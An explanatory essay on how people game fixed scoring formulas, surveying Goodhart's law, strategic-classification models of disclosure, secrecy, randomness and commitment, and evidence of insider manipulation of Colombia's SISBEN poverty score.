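# Gaming of fixed risk scores and the case for human discretion

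## The argument that fixed scores need a human judge

Banks, tax offices, welfare agencies and employers often sort people with a fixed score, a formula that turns recorded facts about a case into a number in the same way each time until someone revises it. The formula cannot directly measure what the decision maker wants to know, such as whether a borrower will repay, so it uses proxies, which are measurable features that were associated with repayment in the past. People who learn which features count can change them without becoming more likely to repay. This possibility is the basis of an argument for human discretion, meaning a person's authority to decide, to override a score or to choose whom to examine, on grounds not fixed in advance.

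Suppose a lender publishes its formula and approves everyone who scores at least 60 points. Having a savings account adds 10 points, because past customers with savings accounts repaid more often. Of 1,000 applicants who score between 60 and 69 without gaming the formula, 5 percent would default. Another 500 have no account and score between 50 and 59, and 15 percent of them would default. These 500 learn that an account opened last week with a borrowed deposit also earns 10 points, and they all open one. The lender now approves 1,500 people in the 60 to 69 band, and 125 of them default, which is 8.3 percent. It could not have seen this increase coming from its old data. It also can't simply raise the cut-off to 70, because that would turn away the 950 people in the original group who would have repaid.

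### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

The lender's problem is an instance of Goodhart's law. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, described the "troublesome and at times unhappy" experience of British monetary policy after the authorities changed their methods in 1971. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original wording, which says that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart did not say the better-known line that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, as the blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* points out, and he did not object to targets in general. According to Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, the law concerns genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the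 data were collected. In the lender's case, savings accounts did predict repayment as long as nobody opened one to please the lender.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. This principle, known as Campbell's law, also applies to the people who compile the number, who may feel as much pressure as the people it describes.

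Robert Lucas explained how this happens in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). An economic model estimated from past data reflects how people behaved when they were doing the best they could under the old policy. When the policy changes, their best course of action changes too, so the old estimates no longer hold. The Lucas critique implies that ten more years of records from before publication would not have helped the lender.

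### The premises, and the reply

None of the three warnings mentions a human judge. To get from them to human discretion takes several steps:

1. A fixed score treats the same recorded facts in the same way until someone revises it.
2. Decision subjects, the people or firms about whom the decision is made, learn which facts count.
3. Some of them change those facts and leave the underlying quality as it was, so the score predicts worse than it did on past data.
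4. A human judge can notice a new trick and adapt, or can see things that the score omits.
5. A human judge should therefore keep some authority, even where the score predicts better than human judges on past data.

The last clause is the contentious one. A test on past records usually scores people who had no reason to respond to the formula, so success on that test is weak evidence of how the formula will do after publication. In *The Algorithm Game*, a law review article on how people and scoring systems respond to each other, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) ask whether proxies that look better than other ways of deciding can become worse once people game them. This can happen, but it depends on how much gaming worsens the proxies. Gaming raised the imaginary lender's default rate from 5 to 8.3 percent. If its loan officers, using their own judgement, would have approved the same number of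 people with a default rate of 10 percent, the gamed formula is still the better tool.

The argument credits human judges with two abilities, and a judge might have one without the other. The first is adapting when a trick spreads. The second is seeing what the score omits by using soft information, meaning impressions and local knowledge that are hard to record or verify, unlike hard information such as income or past defaults. Bambauer and Zarsky give some support to the claim about the first ability. They argue that machines are more open to systematic gaming because they are more rigid and consistent, while humans are less rigid "for good and for ill". They offer reasoning for this but no measurements. The drawback is considerable, because a person's assessment will depend on who assesses him and when. This inconsistency makes tricks less dependable, but it also makes decisions less dependable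 for people who aren't cheating.

A human judge also needs proxies. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that even a so-called holistic assessment applies rules to proxies, sometimes by instincts that the judge could not explain. One of their examples involves no machine. Guidelines for American highway police, from a project called Operation Pipeline, told officers to look for signs of a drug courier, such as a keychain with a single key, fast-food bags, or an air freshener. They sort the possible responses to these guidelines into four kinds of gaming.

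- Avoidance: the courier takes a road that the police do not watch.
- Altered conduct: he clears out the wrappers and adds some keys to the ring.
- Altered input: the subject falsifies the information itself, as a taxpayer does who misreports income.
- Obfuscation: the drug ring sends out innocent drivers with single keys and plenty of rubbish on the back seat, until the signs mean nothing.

The reply to this argument is that people can also game a human judge, by charming or misleading her. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, imagine an exam candidate who repeatedly acts suspiciously without doing anything wrong until the invigilator stops checking, and who then cheats. The candidate gets away with it because the invigilator has adapted. Judges can also be swayed by pressure. An elected judge may give too much weight to the damage to her own reputation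 if someone she releases reoffends, and too little to the harm of detaining people needlessly. And a person with the authority to depart from a formula for a good reason can also do so for a bribe.

Insider gaming is gaming by the staff or officials who enter, check or use the data, such as a clerk who takes a bribe to enter a false income for an applicant. Bambauer and Zarsky leave it out because they define gaming as something the subject of the score does. But it bears directly on the case for discretion, because the person added as a safeguard can take a bribe, which a formula cannot, and so may be the one who games the score.

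### Gaming, improvement and error correction

People who change their behaviour because of a score may be improving rather than gaming it. Gaming here means changing the information a score or a judge uses so as to look more deserving without being so, while improvement means changing the real quality being assessed. Bambauer and Zarsky give the example of a health score built from food purchases and the readings of a Fitbit, a wearable step counter. A customer who buys carrots without eating them and straps the Fitbit to the dog is gaming, because the estimate changes but the customer's health does not. If the same customer takes up exercise and eats properly, the score goes up because their health has improved.

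Gaming a score is clearly different from real improvement in theory, but the two can be very hard to tell apart in practice. Bambauer and Zarsky count prospective home buyers who start using credit cards and paying them off as gamers, because they say doing so does not make them more responsible debtors. Cofone and Strandburg describe someone who learns what raises a credit score, pays her debts on time and keeps her borrowing low relative to her salary, and they call the disclosure a tutorial in good financial behaviour. These borrowers act in nearly the same way, and both readings rest on an assumption about how they will behave later. Only later repayment records could show which reading is right, so a rise in scores after the criteria are published is weak evidence of gaming by itself.

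Cofone and Strandburg distinguish both of these from a third response, which they call error correction. When job applicants change their names to get past a screening system that has learned the bias of earlier hiring decisions, they fool the system and the decision improves. Cofone and Strandburg admit that another case is more controversial. A defendant who is unlikely to be violent hides a drug addiction from a tool that predicts any new arrest, when the policy is to detain only people likely to be violent. Van den Boom goes further in *The right to game AI-systems*, proposing that gaming should count as a legitimate form of contestation in insurance, health and welfare. She presents this proposal as speculative, and it does not solve the lender's problem, because the 75 new defaults are real losses. But error correction does weaken the argument for discretion, because a vigilant judge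 who stops it makes the decisions worse.

### When publishing a score leads to gaming

Decision makers who fear gaming often keep the formula secret. Cofone and Strandburg's 2019 article is mainly an attack on that habit. They list four conditions and argue that a disclosure cannot seriously add to harmful gaming unless all of them hold:

- the proxy is only loosely tied to the quality that ought to decide the matter;
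- subjects can change the feature that the disclosure reveals;
- the change is cheap enough, alone or together with any others it requires, to be worth making;
- the change improves the score without improving the subject's real eligibility.

The savings account in the lender's formula meets all four conditions, but many features fail at least one. An employer who prefers tall shelf-stockers can say so freely because applicants can't change their height. A drug smuggler who learns that buying last-minute plane tickets with cash attracts attention could stop doing it, but if that practice keeps his business hidden, stopping may hurt him more than it helps. Complexity also makes gaming harder. If a score combines many features and the decision maker publishes the list without the weights, a subject may not know which changes to make, or may need to make several at once.

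Cofone and Strandburg add that Canadian banks have published their mortgage criteria since 2008 without visible gaming. They give no measurement of this, and successful gaming would not be visible. Their conditions also concern the effect of disclosure, but people learn about scores in other ways too. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) cites research finding that Uber drivers shared what they knew in online communities and found ways around the company's management software, which Uber then kept revising. Secrecy may only delay such learning when a proxy is weak and easy to change.

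In their 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg treat agencies and firms as agents who act for the public but whose interests partly diverge from the public's. Disclosure can bring an agency embarrassment, liability, and perhaps the expense of building a better score, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The agency may even lose when subjects improve, if it then has to provide a service to more of them. So one should expect decision makers to overstate the risk of gaming when secrecy spares them scrutiny. New York City's school officials have cited both trade secrets and the fear that parents would game the admissions lottery as reasons to keep its details from families. Cofone and Strandburg do not show that these officials exaggerated, and an argument from incentives cannot establish how often anyone does. Their remedy is modest enough to be justified despite that uncertainty. Decision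 makers would publish their error rates, by type of error and by social group, which would give subjects no information they could use to cheat. A lopsided pattern would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the details that people could exploit might go only to an auditor.

Cofone and Strandburg direct their argument at secrecy, but the same incentive applies to human discretion. An official who says that only an experienced person can catch the cheats is also asking for a kind of decision that outsiders find hard to check. However, Cofone and Strandburg point out that automation moves discretion, rather than removing it, to whoever chooses the data, the features and the outcome that the score predicts. Those people exercise their judgement before they have seen the applicant.

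### The rival remedies

A human judge is only one way to deal with gaming. Bambauer and Zarsky describe how a score's designer can counter it, and Cofone and Strandburg add their own preference.

The argument assumes that subjects learn the score, which secrecy can prevent. But secrecy also keeps the formula from people who would have improved it or contested a mistake, and the law sometimes rules it out. American police, for example, must document and explain the basis for most stops and searches. The argument also assumes that the score is stable, which frequent revision can prevent. Bambauer and Zarsky observe that systems based on machine learning often change as new data arrive, and to that extent the argument does not apply to them. It is an argument against fixed scores, not against automation. Examining some cases at random, whatever their score, makes gaming less certain to work,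 but it treats similar people differently. The US Constitution also limits this approach for American police, who may not stop people at random to keep criminals guessing.

The designer can also choose inputs that are harder to fake. Police can station patrols at bridges, which couriers cannot easily avoid, and use dogs, because some drugs smell no matter how the driver behaves. A lender can take income from a third party's records instead of the applicant's word, which works as long as nobody has bribed the third party. Cofone and Strandburg favour a stronger proxy where one is affordable. A software firm invites gaming if it screens applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines, but if it uses verified grades in software engineering, most applicants can raise their standing only by learning the subject. But the inputs hardest to fake include those that nobody can change, and a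 score built from them gives people no way to improve.

Given these remedies, the argument has to show that a human judge does better than a published formula with some of these repairs, or adds something to the repaired version. Doing better than the same formula left unmaintained is not enough. The predictions of [formal models of gaming](#) about this comparison depend on assumptions about costs and information, and the evidence from real decisions varies a good deal between settings.

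Four questions make the cases comparable. The first is whether the decision subjects or insiders do the gaming. Bambauer and Zarsky expect wealthier and better-educated subjects to do more of it, since gaming takes information, time and money, and fewer scruples also help. The second is whether they change their conduct, the record of it, or the impression they make on a judge. The third is whether the real risk changes too. If it does, the response is improvement and the score has worked as intended. The fourth is what the human adds and what the human lets through. Both matter, because an inspector who catches ten false claims but lets twenty through for friends looks successful if only the catches are counted.

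## What models of gaming say about fixed, secret and adaptive decisions

Economists and computer scientists have both modelled the lender's problem as a game between a decision maker and her subjects. Computer scientists call this field strategic classification, the study of prediction rules whose subjects change their features in response. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) credits Brückner and Scheffer (2011) with one of the first versions of the game, which they developed with spam filters in mind. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) made it a general model of decisions about people in *Strategic Classification*. Their opening example is a school that predicts how well a child will do from the number of books at home, which parents can raise by adding books that nobody reads.

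The decision maker in these models can be a person, a committee or a computer. The results depend on whether the decision maker keeps to a published rule, hides the rule, decides partly at random or revises the rule quickly. For each of these defences, we therefore have to ask whether a human judge provides it and whether a machine could provide it more cheaply.

### A published cut-off

Hardt and colleagues call their players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts some people and refuses others. Contestant reads the rule and alters her features only if acceptance is worth more to her than the alteration costs. Both players know that cost. Jury wants the rule's decisions on the altered features to match the correct decisions for the original ones. Jury can predict how Contestant will respond to any rule, so Jury picks the one that will sort people best after they respond.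 The result is a strategy-robust rule, meaning a scoring rule estimated so that it still works after people have responded to it.

Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants whose real credit score, before any gaming, is at least 620. Each ten points of gaming costs an applicant 1, approval is worth 3, and applicants game if the gain at least covers the cost. There are ten applicants at every score. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 620, anyone up to 30 points below it games, and the lender approves 300 people whose real scores lie between 590 and 619. If it publishes 650 instead, only people with real scores of 620 or more reach the cut-off. The lender then approves the right people, but a qualified applicant at 630 has to game 20 points, at a cost of 2. For an applicant at 620 the cost is 3, which is all that approval is worth to her. Altogether, 300 qualified people bear an average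 cost of 1.55 each for an approval that would have cost them nothing if nobody gamed.

All 300 of them end up with a score of exactly 650. Bunching, an unnatural concentration of cases just on the favourable side of a cut-off, is a common sign of manipulation. The extra people at the cut-off were all bad risks when it was 620, but they are all good risks when it is 650. So bunching shows that people are responding to a cut-off, but not whether the lender is approving the wrong people.

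In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average cost a qualified person must incur to be accepted. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, a decision maker can do better than with the cut-off that ignores gaming only by increasing this burden. They recommend a cut-off between the two extremes. In the example, a cut-off of 635 would let in 150 unqualified people and make 150 qualified ones incur an average cost of 0.8. The burden may also fall unevenly. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher cut-off would widen the gap between the two groups' costs of qualifying. Milli and colleagues assumed a cost for each extra point and did not measure actual gaming.

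The cut-off of 650 works so well only because gaming costs every applicant the same. Suppose instead that ten extra points cost some applicants 2 and others 0.5. The first group can add only 15 points, so the lender turns down a qualified applicant with a real score of 630. The second group can add 60, so an unqualified applicant with a real score of 590 gets in. No cut-off corrects both errors, because raising the cut-off keeps out more skilled gamers but also more qualified people who are bad at gaming.

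The designer must also know what gaming costs and be able to compute the best response to it. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for costs like those in the books example, where the cost of a change is roughly the value of the end state minus the value of the starting state. They prove that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes finding the exact optimum as intractable. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using rough cost estimates and simulated gaming. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming, and even when the cost estimates were somewhat wrong.

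Learning such a rule is harder when the designer sees only gamed data. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a machine can learn a kind of rule when nobody games it, it can also learn it when people do. However, if the machine decides case by case and never sees people's original features in advance, its worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of changes open to each person, rather than to the logarithm of that number. An experienced loan officer may well know better than an analyst which changes are possible and how difficult or expensive they are, but the analyst needs this knowledge when drawing up the rule, not in every decision.

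### Deciding after the gaming has happened

People's differing ability to game is central to the model of Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. It also bears most directly on the idea that a human judge should adapt to what she sees. A simplified version has a lender who sets the size of each customer's credit line according to a score. With everything measured as a difference from the average,

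observed score = true quality + b × gaming ability

credit line = b × observed score

Here b is the weight that the lender gives to the score. It appears in the first line because raising a score pays better when the score counts for more. Suppose that true quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated and vary equally. The lender wants the credit line to match true quality, so its error is b² × gaming ability − (1 − b) × true quality. The average squared error, in units of the variance of true quality, is

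loss = (1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to real differences between customers, and the second is the loss from rewarding those who game well.

| What the lender does | Weight b | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trusts it as if nobody gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keeps adapting to the latest data | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.289 |

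The naive lender estimated its formula on data from before anyone gamed, when the score matched true quality exactly, so it set the weight b at 1. Once customers game the score, this lender does no better than if it ignored the score. An adaptive lender re-estimates the weight on the gamed data and finds that 0.5 now fits best. Customers then game less, the score becomes more informative, and the best weight rises to 0.8. Further updates move the weight to 0.61, then 0.73, and it settles at about 0.68, where the weight in use is also the one that best fits the resulting data.

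Commitment means sticking to a rule announced in advance, even when another decision looks better once the data are in. A lender that can do this should choose a weight of 0.59. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely harms the match between credit lines and the information in the score, because that match is the best possible at 0.68. But it makes customers game less, which improves the information. Frankel and Kartik prove that in their model the best committed rule always puts less weight on the data than the adaptive one.

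Because customers game less when the lender commits, its new data support a weight of 0.74. Switching to that weight would cut the loss to 0.258, but only until customers expected the switch. They would then game more, and the lender would gradually return to a weight of 0.68 and a loss of 0.318.

A human judge who decides each case on its merits is in the same position as the adaptive lender. By the time she opens a file, any gaming has already happened, and her decision can't undo it. She sensibly gives the score the weight the evidence supports, and applicants can foresee that she will. She allows for gaming by discounting the score by about a third, but she ignores how her trust in this file affects what the next applicant does. Her freedom to adapt, which advocates of discretion count as a strength, therefore leads her to trust gamed data more than she should.

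This does not favour machines as such, because a formula that the lender re-estimates every month from recent data also ends up at 0.68. Many lenders may be unable to commit, because a bank that deliberately underused credit information would lose out to competitors that didn't, as Frankel and Kartik point out. A single tax office or welfare agency has more room to commit.

The advantage of commitment is also modest in this example, since adapting removes 96 percent of the loss that the best commitment would remove. An adaptive judge is therefore far better than a naive formula that nobody revises and only slightly worse than a well-designed one. The gap can be much larger when the people who game most have the lowest quality, as with online sellers who both buy fake reviews and cut corners on their products. In Frankel and Kartik's most extreme case, the adaptive decision maker does hardly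 better than one who ignores the data, while the committed one gets almost every decision right. They offer their model as a qualitative guide, so these figures are not predictions for an actual bank. They mention that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight have tried a strategy-robust rule in a field experiment.

### New tricks and new information

The comparison assumes that the designer knows in advance how much gaming each weight will provoke. Suppose a new trick doubles that gaming, so that the loss becomes (1 − b)² + 4b⁴. The lender committed to 0.59 now loses 0.652, while a judge who adapts to the new data settles at a weight of 0.5 and loses 0.500. Once the designer learns of the trick and commits to a new weight of about 0.42, the loss falls to 0.461 and the formula again does better than the judge. The judge therefore does better only between the arrival of the trick and the revision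 of the formula. With these numbers, a judge who adapts at once does better on average if such intervals take up more than about 16 percent of the time. In this model, then, the usefulness of human judges against new tricks depends on how often tricks appear and how quickly the designer responds.

The judge in the model also sees only the score. The case for discretion relies heavily on soft information, and even a little of it would change the result. Suppose the adaptive judge also forms an impression of each customer that customers cannot influence and whose errors are unrelated to gaming ability. If that impression had a correlation of only about 0.38 with true quality, it would lower her loss to 0.289, the same as that of the committed formula without it. A better impression would make her loss lower than the formula's.

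But if a customer can improve the judge's impression by being charming, the impression can be gamed like any other score. And if the judge can record her impression as a rating, the lender can add the rating to the formula with a fixed weight and keep the advantage of commitment. Soft information is therefore a reason to have a person supply evidence, but it justifies letting her decide only if she can use it and cannot usefully record it.

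Frankel and Kartik also assume that all the response is gaming. If the skill that raises a student's test score also helps her in later courses, a college may want to measure that skill too. More weight on the test can then be better than less. The same can be true if the decision maker values the effort people put into scoring well.

### Secrecy

Secrecy may only delay gaming, and Hardt and colleagues call it "not a robust solution". Later models cover the period when people are still working out the rule. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, consider a lender that expects gaming, chooses a strategy-robust rule and keeps it secret. In the earlier example, the lender would require a score of 650. A qualified applicant at 630 who thinks the cut-off is 620 leaves her score alone, and the lender refuses her. Another who thinks it is 640 pays to raise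 her score by ten points, and the lender still refuses her.

Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in the error rate the price of opacity. They estimated it with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, by simulating applicants who learned about the secret rule from other people's results. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few results, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had few results to learn from, the secret rule refused roughly half of the qualified applicants whom the published rule would have approved, so secrecy most harms people with few contacts.

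These figures come from simulated gaming that used the site's own risk ratings as a proxy for repayment. The price of opacity can also be negative, because an unqualified applicant who guesses the rule wrong sometimes fails to game it. The comparison is between open and hidden versions of a rule designed for people who know it, so it does not cover a rule that assumes no gaming and stays so well hidden that nobody games it.

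Secrecy can also cause trouble when the rule keeps changing. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, suppose that people cannot see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones, as university applicants do when they go by earlier years' admission scores. Some people therefore change their features in ways that make no sense under the current rule. The decision maker sees only the changed features, so she finds it harder to learn from her mistakes. In the worst case, she makes several times as many mistakes as she would if she published each rule. One of the multipliers is 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old rules. This multiplier is 10 when γ = 0.9. The result assumes that some perfect rule exists, and because it covers only the worst case, it does not show that hiding a rule usually does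 this much harm.

Publishing a rule can even help a firm when one of its criteria rewards real improvement. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, model an employer that uses two features. One makes workers more productive and takes effort to acquire, and the other is merely more common among talented people. When the employer hides its rule, talented applicants can rely on the second feature to stand out. When it publishes the rule, less talented applicants copy that feature, so it no longer distinguishes the two groups, and talented applicants have to put more effort into the productive one. The employer gains if this effort separates the groups or makes everyone productive enough. Applicants often lose, because they have to make the extra effort. Publishing a criterion like the savings account brings no such benefit.

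In some settings, uncertainty about the criteria does reduce gaming. Frankel and Kartik report that Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied how random reward schemes can reduce gaming and improve effort among workers with several tasks. A worker who doesn't know which task will count has a reason to do all of them properly.

A human judge keeps some of her criteria secret without trying, because she could not write them all down. This has the same drawbacks as any other secrecy, since people who know her, or who have paid someone who does, learn what she likes, while qualified strangers guess wrong. Her one advantage over a secret formula is that she can tell a promising applicant what is missing from the file. But keeping a formula secret costs less than employing a judge, because its owner only has to refrain from publishing it, as the US tax authority does with the formula it uses to choose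 returns for audit. Secrecy therefore gives little reason to add a human judge.

### Randomness

Braverman and Garg (2020) show in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* that randomness can make decisions based on a single feature more accurate and less wasteful. In the credit example, suppose the lender announces, instead of a cut-off, that the chance of approval rises evenly from zero at a score of 600 to 100% at 640. Each extra point then raises the chance of approval by 2.5 percentage points. Since approval is worth 3, this is a gain of 0.075, which is less than the 0.1 that the point costs, so nobody games the score.

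| Lender's rule | Unqualified approved | Qualified refused | Total spent on gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 620 | 300 | 0 | 465 |
| Cut-off of 650 | 0 | 0 | 465 |
| Chance rising from 600 to 640 | 47.5 on average | 52.5 on average | 0 |

The lottery makes a third as many errors as the cut-off of 620, and it spares qualified people the cost of gaming to reach 650. But like random checks, it treats applicants with identical scores unequally. The lender also needs to know roughly what gaming costs. If points cost half as much as the lender thought, each one would be worth buying, and gaming would return.

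Randomness helps a decision maker less when she is still learning the right rule. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies one who draws a rule at random for each case. When some perfect rule exists, drawing rules at random reduces her worst-case number of mistakes only up to a certain number of cases. If each person can make ten different changes, that limit is about 100 cases, ignoring constant factors, multiplied by a measure of how hard the right rule is to learn. Beyond that limit, she can do no better in the worst case than the standard bound for learners who use no randomness.

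They also report that a learner does better if she shows each person the drawn rule before they respond. If she hides the draw, her excess mistakes may grow in proportion to the number of cases. In the credit lottery, by contrast, revealing the draw would bring the gaming back. The two results apply to different problems, because the lender already knows which applicants it wants and what gaming costs them.

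Human judges introduce randomness when they disagree with one another. If loan officers had private cut-offs spread evenly between 600 and 640, and applicants couldn't tell which officer they would get, applicants would face the same lottery as in the table. This inconsistency, which critics of human judgement complain about, would stop the gaming. But officers' disagreements are unlikely to be spread so evenly, and may depend on an applicant's accent or the time of day. The protection also fails if a broker can steer a client to a lenient officer. A computer can easily draw a random number, and the lender can choose the odds, publish them and let an auditor check them.

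### Speed of revision

The remaining defence is to change the rule faster than people can learn it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the relative speed of the two sides determines which one responds to the other. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write whatever gets past it. If its owner retrains it every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers effectively move first, because they have to choose messages that will still do well after the retraining. Ride-hailing drivers have done something similar by logging off together until the pricing software detected a shortage of drivers and raised fares.

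Zrnic and colleagues prove that when the decision maker uses logistic regression, a common kind of statistical model, and people's real quality does not change, both sides prefer the outcome in which the subjects lead, or move first. This can be reconciled with Frankel and Kartik's preference for a slow and committed decision maker, because the two papers make different comparisons. Frankel and Kartik compare commitment with an outcome in which neither side leads, while Zrnic and colleagues compare two outcomes in which one side does. Zrnic and colleagues also treat the subjects as making a single collective choice. That may fit drivers who log off together, or a gang that sends most of the spam, but it does not fit separate loan applicants, because no one of them can change the bank's rule by holding back. Wang and colleagues decline to treat job applicants as leaders for the same reason.

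Fast revision can also give people a reason to game the revision process. Someone who will be assessed again may act unusually now so that the system learns something that helps them later. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) delays revisions to make this less rewarding, and shows that the resulting loss of accuracy grows only slowly as people look further ahead. The decision maker may also not need to revise quickly, because ways of gaming a system take time to spread. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who traded tips on Amazon's recommendation system in private chat groups. They suggest raising a cut-off gradually as people learn to game it, so that qualified people don't bear the full burden from the start.

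Whether a human judge or a machine responds to gaming faster depends on how soon outcomes are known. A spam filter's owner learns within hours which messages users throw away, and no human reader could keep up with the retraining. Credit outcomes take longer. In the data that Milli and colleagues used, a default meant a debt unpaid for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. A lender that waits for such records may discover the trick with the borrowed deposit two years late, whereas a loan officer who sees three brand-new accounts in a week can ask where the money came from. Software could flag the sudden rise in new accounts, or the bunching at a cut-off, just as early. But neither pattern is enough to tell whether the applicants are bad risks, so a person needs the authority to investigate some of them and to get the formula changed. That is a narrower power than deciding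 each application.

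## Poverty scores in Colombia and Kenya

The models in the previous section mostly assume that decision subjects do the gaming. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) studied a Colombian poverty score and found signs that local officials, who collected and entered the data, did much of the gaming. A later experiment in Kenya took officials out of the process and let phone users try to game a formula. It could therefore measure how much accuracy a decision maker loses by disclosing the formula, and how much of that loss a better formula prevents.

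### How a Colombian family got its score

In the early 1990s, the Colombian government set out to direct more of its social spending to the poor. To identify them, it created a household census called SISBEN, a Spanish abbreviation for System of Beneficiary Selection. SISBEN was a proxy means test, which estimates how poor a family is from features such as its flooring, water supply and schooling, as well as its stated income. The designers wanted the score to reflect long-term living conditions rather than one bad month.

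The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the computer program that calculated the scores. It told municipalities to send interviewers door to door in the poorer neighbourhoods, and people in richer ones could ask for an interview. But the municipalities chose when to hold the interviews, and they processed the answers themselves.

The program added up points for the answers to about 24 questions and gave each family a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. The appendix by Camacho and Conover lists the points for every answer. For an imaginary urban family of two working parents and two children, they could add up like this:

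| Part of the score | Recorded answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Education and job | Main earner began secondary school and works for a firm of five people without social security; family members over 11 average six years of schooling | 11.1 |
| Housing | Brick walls, tiled roof without a ceiling, cement floor, two basic appliances | 17.4 |
| Household | Half the family in work, one room for every two people, income per head a fifth of the minimum wage | 4.3 |
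| Utilities | Piped water, toilet connected to a sewer, rubbish collection | 17.4 |
| Total | | 50.2 |

For most programmes, an urban family needed a score of 47 or less, so this one narrowly fails to qualify. If its floor is recorded as dirt instead of cement, the score falls by 3.7 points to 46.5 and the family qualifies. A false answer about rubbish collection would also make it eligible.

Until 2002 the main benefit of a low score was subsidised public health insurance. After that the government also used the score to allocate housing improvements, food for the elderly and educational subsidies. A family that qualified through a false answer was using money intended for poorer people, though families just above the cut-off were not rich. In a 1993 survey, people with a score of 47 had an income per head of about 49 dollars a month, adjusted for local prices, compared with 36 dollars for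 people who scored 25 or less.

### Interviews before elections, then scores below the cut-off

In the working paper behind their article, Camacho and Conover (2010) analysed records of about 18 million people, roughly 40 percent of Colombia's population, whom municipalities had interviewed in urban areas between 1994 and 2003. They inferred cheating from patterns that honest interviews would be very unlikely to produce, but did not observe it directly.

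From 1994 to 1997, the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, most noticeably before the 1997 election. Many people then believed that anyone interviewed would get the benefits, so a mayor could win votes by sending interviewers, whatever scores the families received. Camacho and Conover call this timing strategic but not necessarily corrupt.

Some time after July 1997, municipal administrators received the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. Scores began to bunch just below the cut-off of 47 in 1998, and the jump at the cut-off grew over the following years. Interviews no longer surged before elections.

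Several checks make innocent explanations unlikely. National household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 show no jump at 47, so the economy probably did not push many families just below the cut-off. The formula does not create the jump either. Camacho and Conover counted how many of its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers lead to each score, and the count changes smoothly around the cut-off. The balance of interviews between richer and poorer neighbourhoods also stayed about the same, so the jump did not come from officials getting better at finding poor families.

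Camacho and Conover explain the change of tactics with a model of a mayor who wants votes and can either hold more interviews before an election or lower some families' scores. In simplified form,

share of ineligible people who get a lower score = V × (1 − P) ÷ cost of cheating

share of interviews that take place before the election = V × P ÷ cost of timing them

P is the share of people who are poor enough to qualify honestly. V rises with the value of holding office, the value of the benefits to voters, and the closeness of the race. Releasing the formula made cheating easier because it showed officials which answers to change. But around the same time, voters were learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which made a lower score a more valuable favour, so it is hard to tell how much of the bunching came from disclosure alone.

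The model predicts more cheating where elections are close, and the data fit this prediction. Camacho and Conover measured the jump in each municipality in the six months before a mayoral election by comparing the share of interviews that scored just below 47 with the share just above. The jump was 0.18 standard deviations larger when the municipality's previous race had been one standard deviation closer (about 18 percentage points of the vote). This association is modest, but it comes from comparing the same municipalities over time. Colombian mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they still had reason to care about their party's prospects and their own later careers.

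The jump was also slightly smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or more newspaper readers. Each additional standard deviation of either was associated with a jump 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations smaller. Camacho and Conover take this as a sign that local scrutiny discourages cheating, but this evidence is weaker because the municipalities may differ in other ways too.

### Who changed the answers

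Bunching alone does not show who caused it. Families can lie to interviewers, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding their possessions or borrowing other people's children for the interview. To find out when the cheating happened, they recalculated each family's score from its recorded answers. Most of the results matched the original scores, and the distribution of recalculated scores also had a jump at 47. So most of the cheats had changed the answers rather than the final score.

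A few municipalities were less careful. Four in one state recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced, all of them below the cut-off. In another eight cases, municipalities recorded a total score of zero, for 14,354 families altogether. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. The records also listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry person for all of them.

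Families could hardly have arranged this by copying their neighbours' answers. They had to show identity cards or birth certificates, and the interviewer could see what the floor was made of. Interviewers are also unlikely to have done it by selling answers one family at a time, because a supervisor would probably have noticed 45,000 nearly identical questionnaires. Most of the evidence therefore points to insider gaming, organised by people who could see and change the records of a whole municipality.

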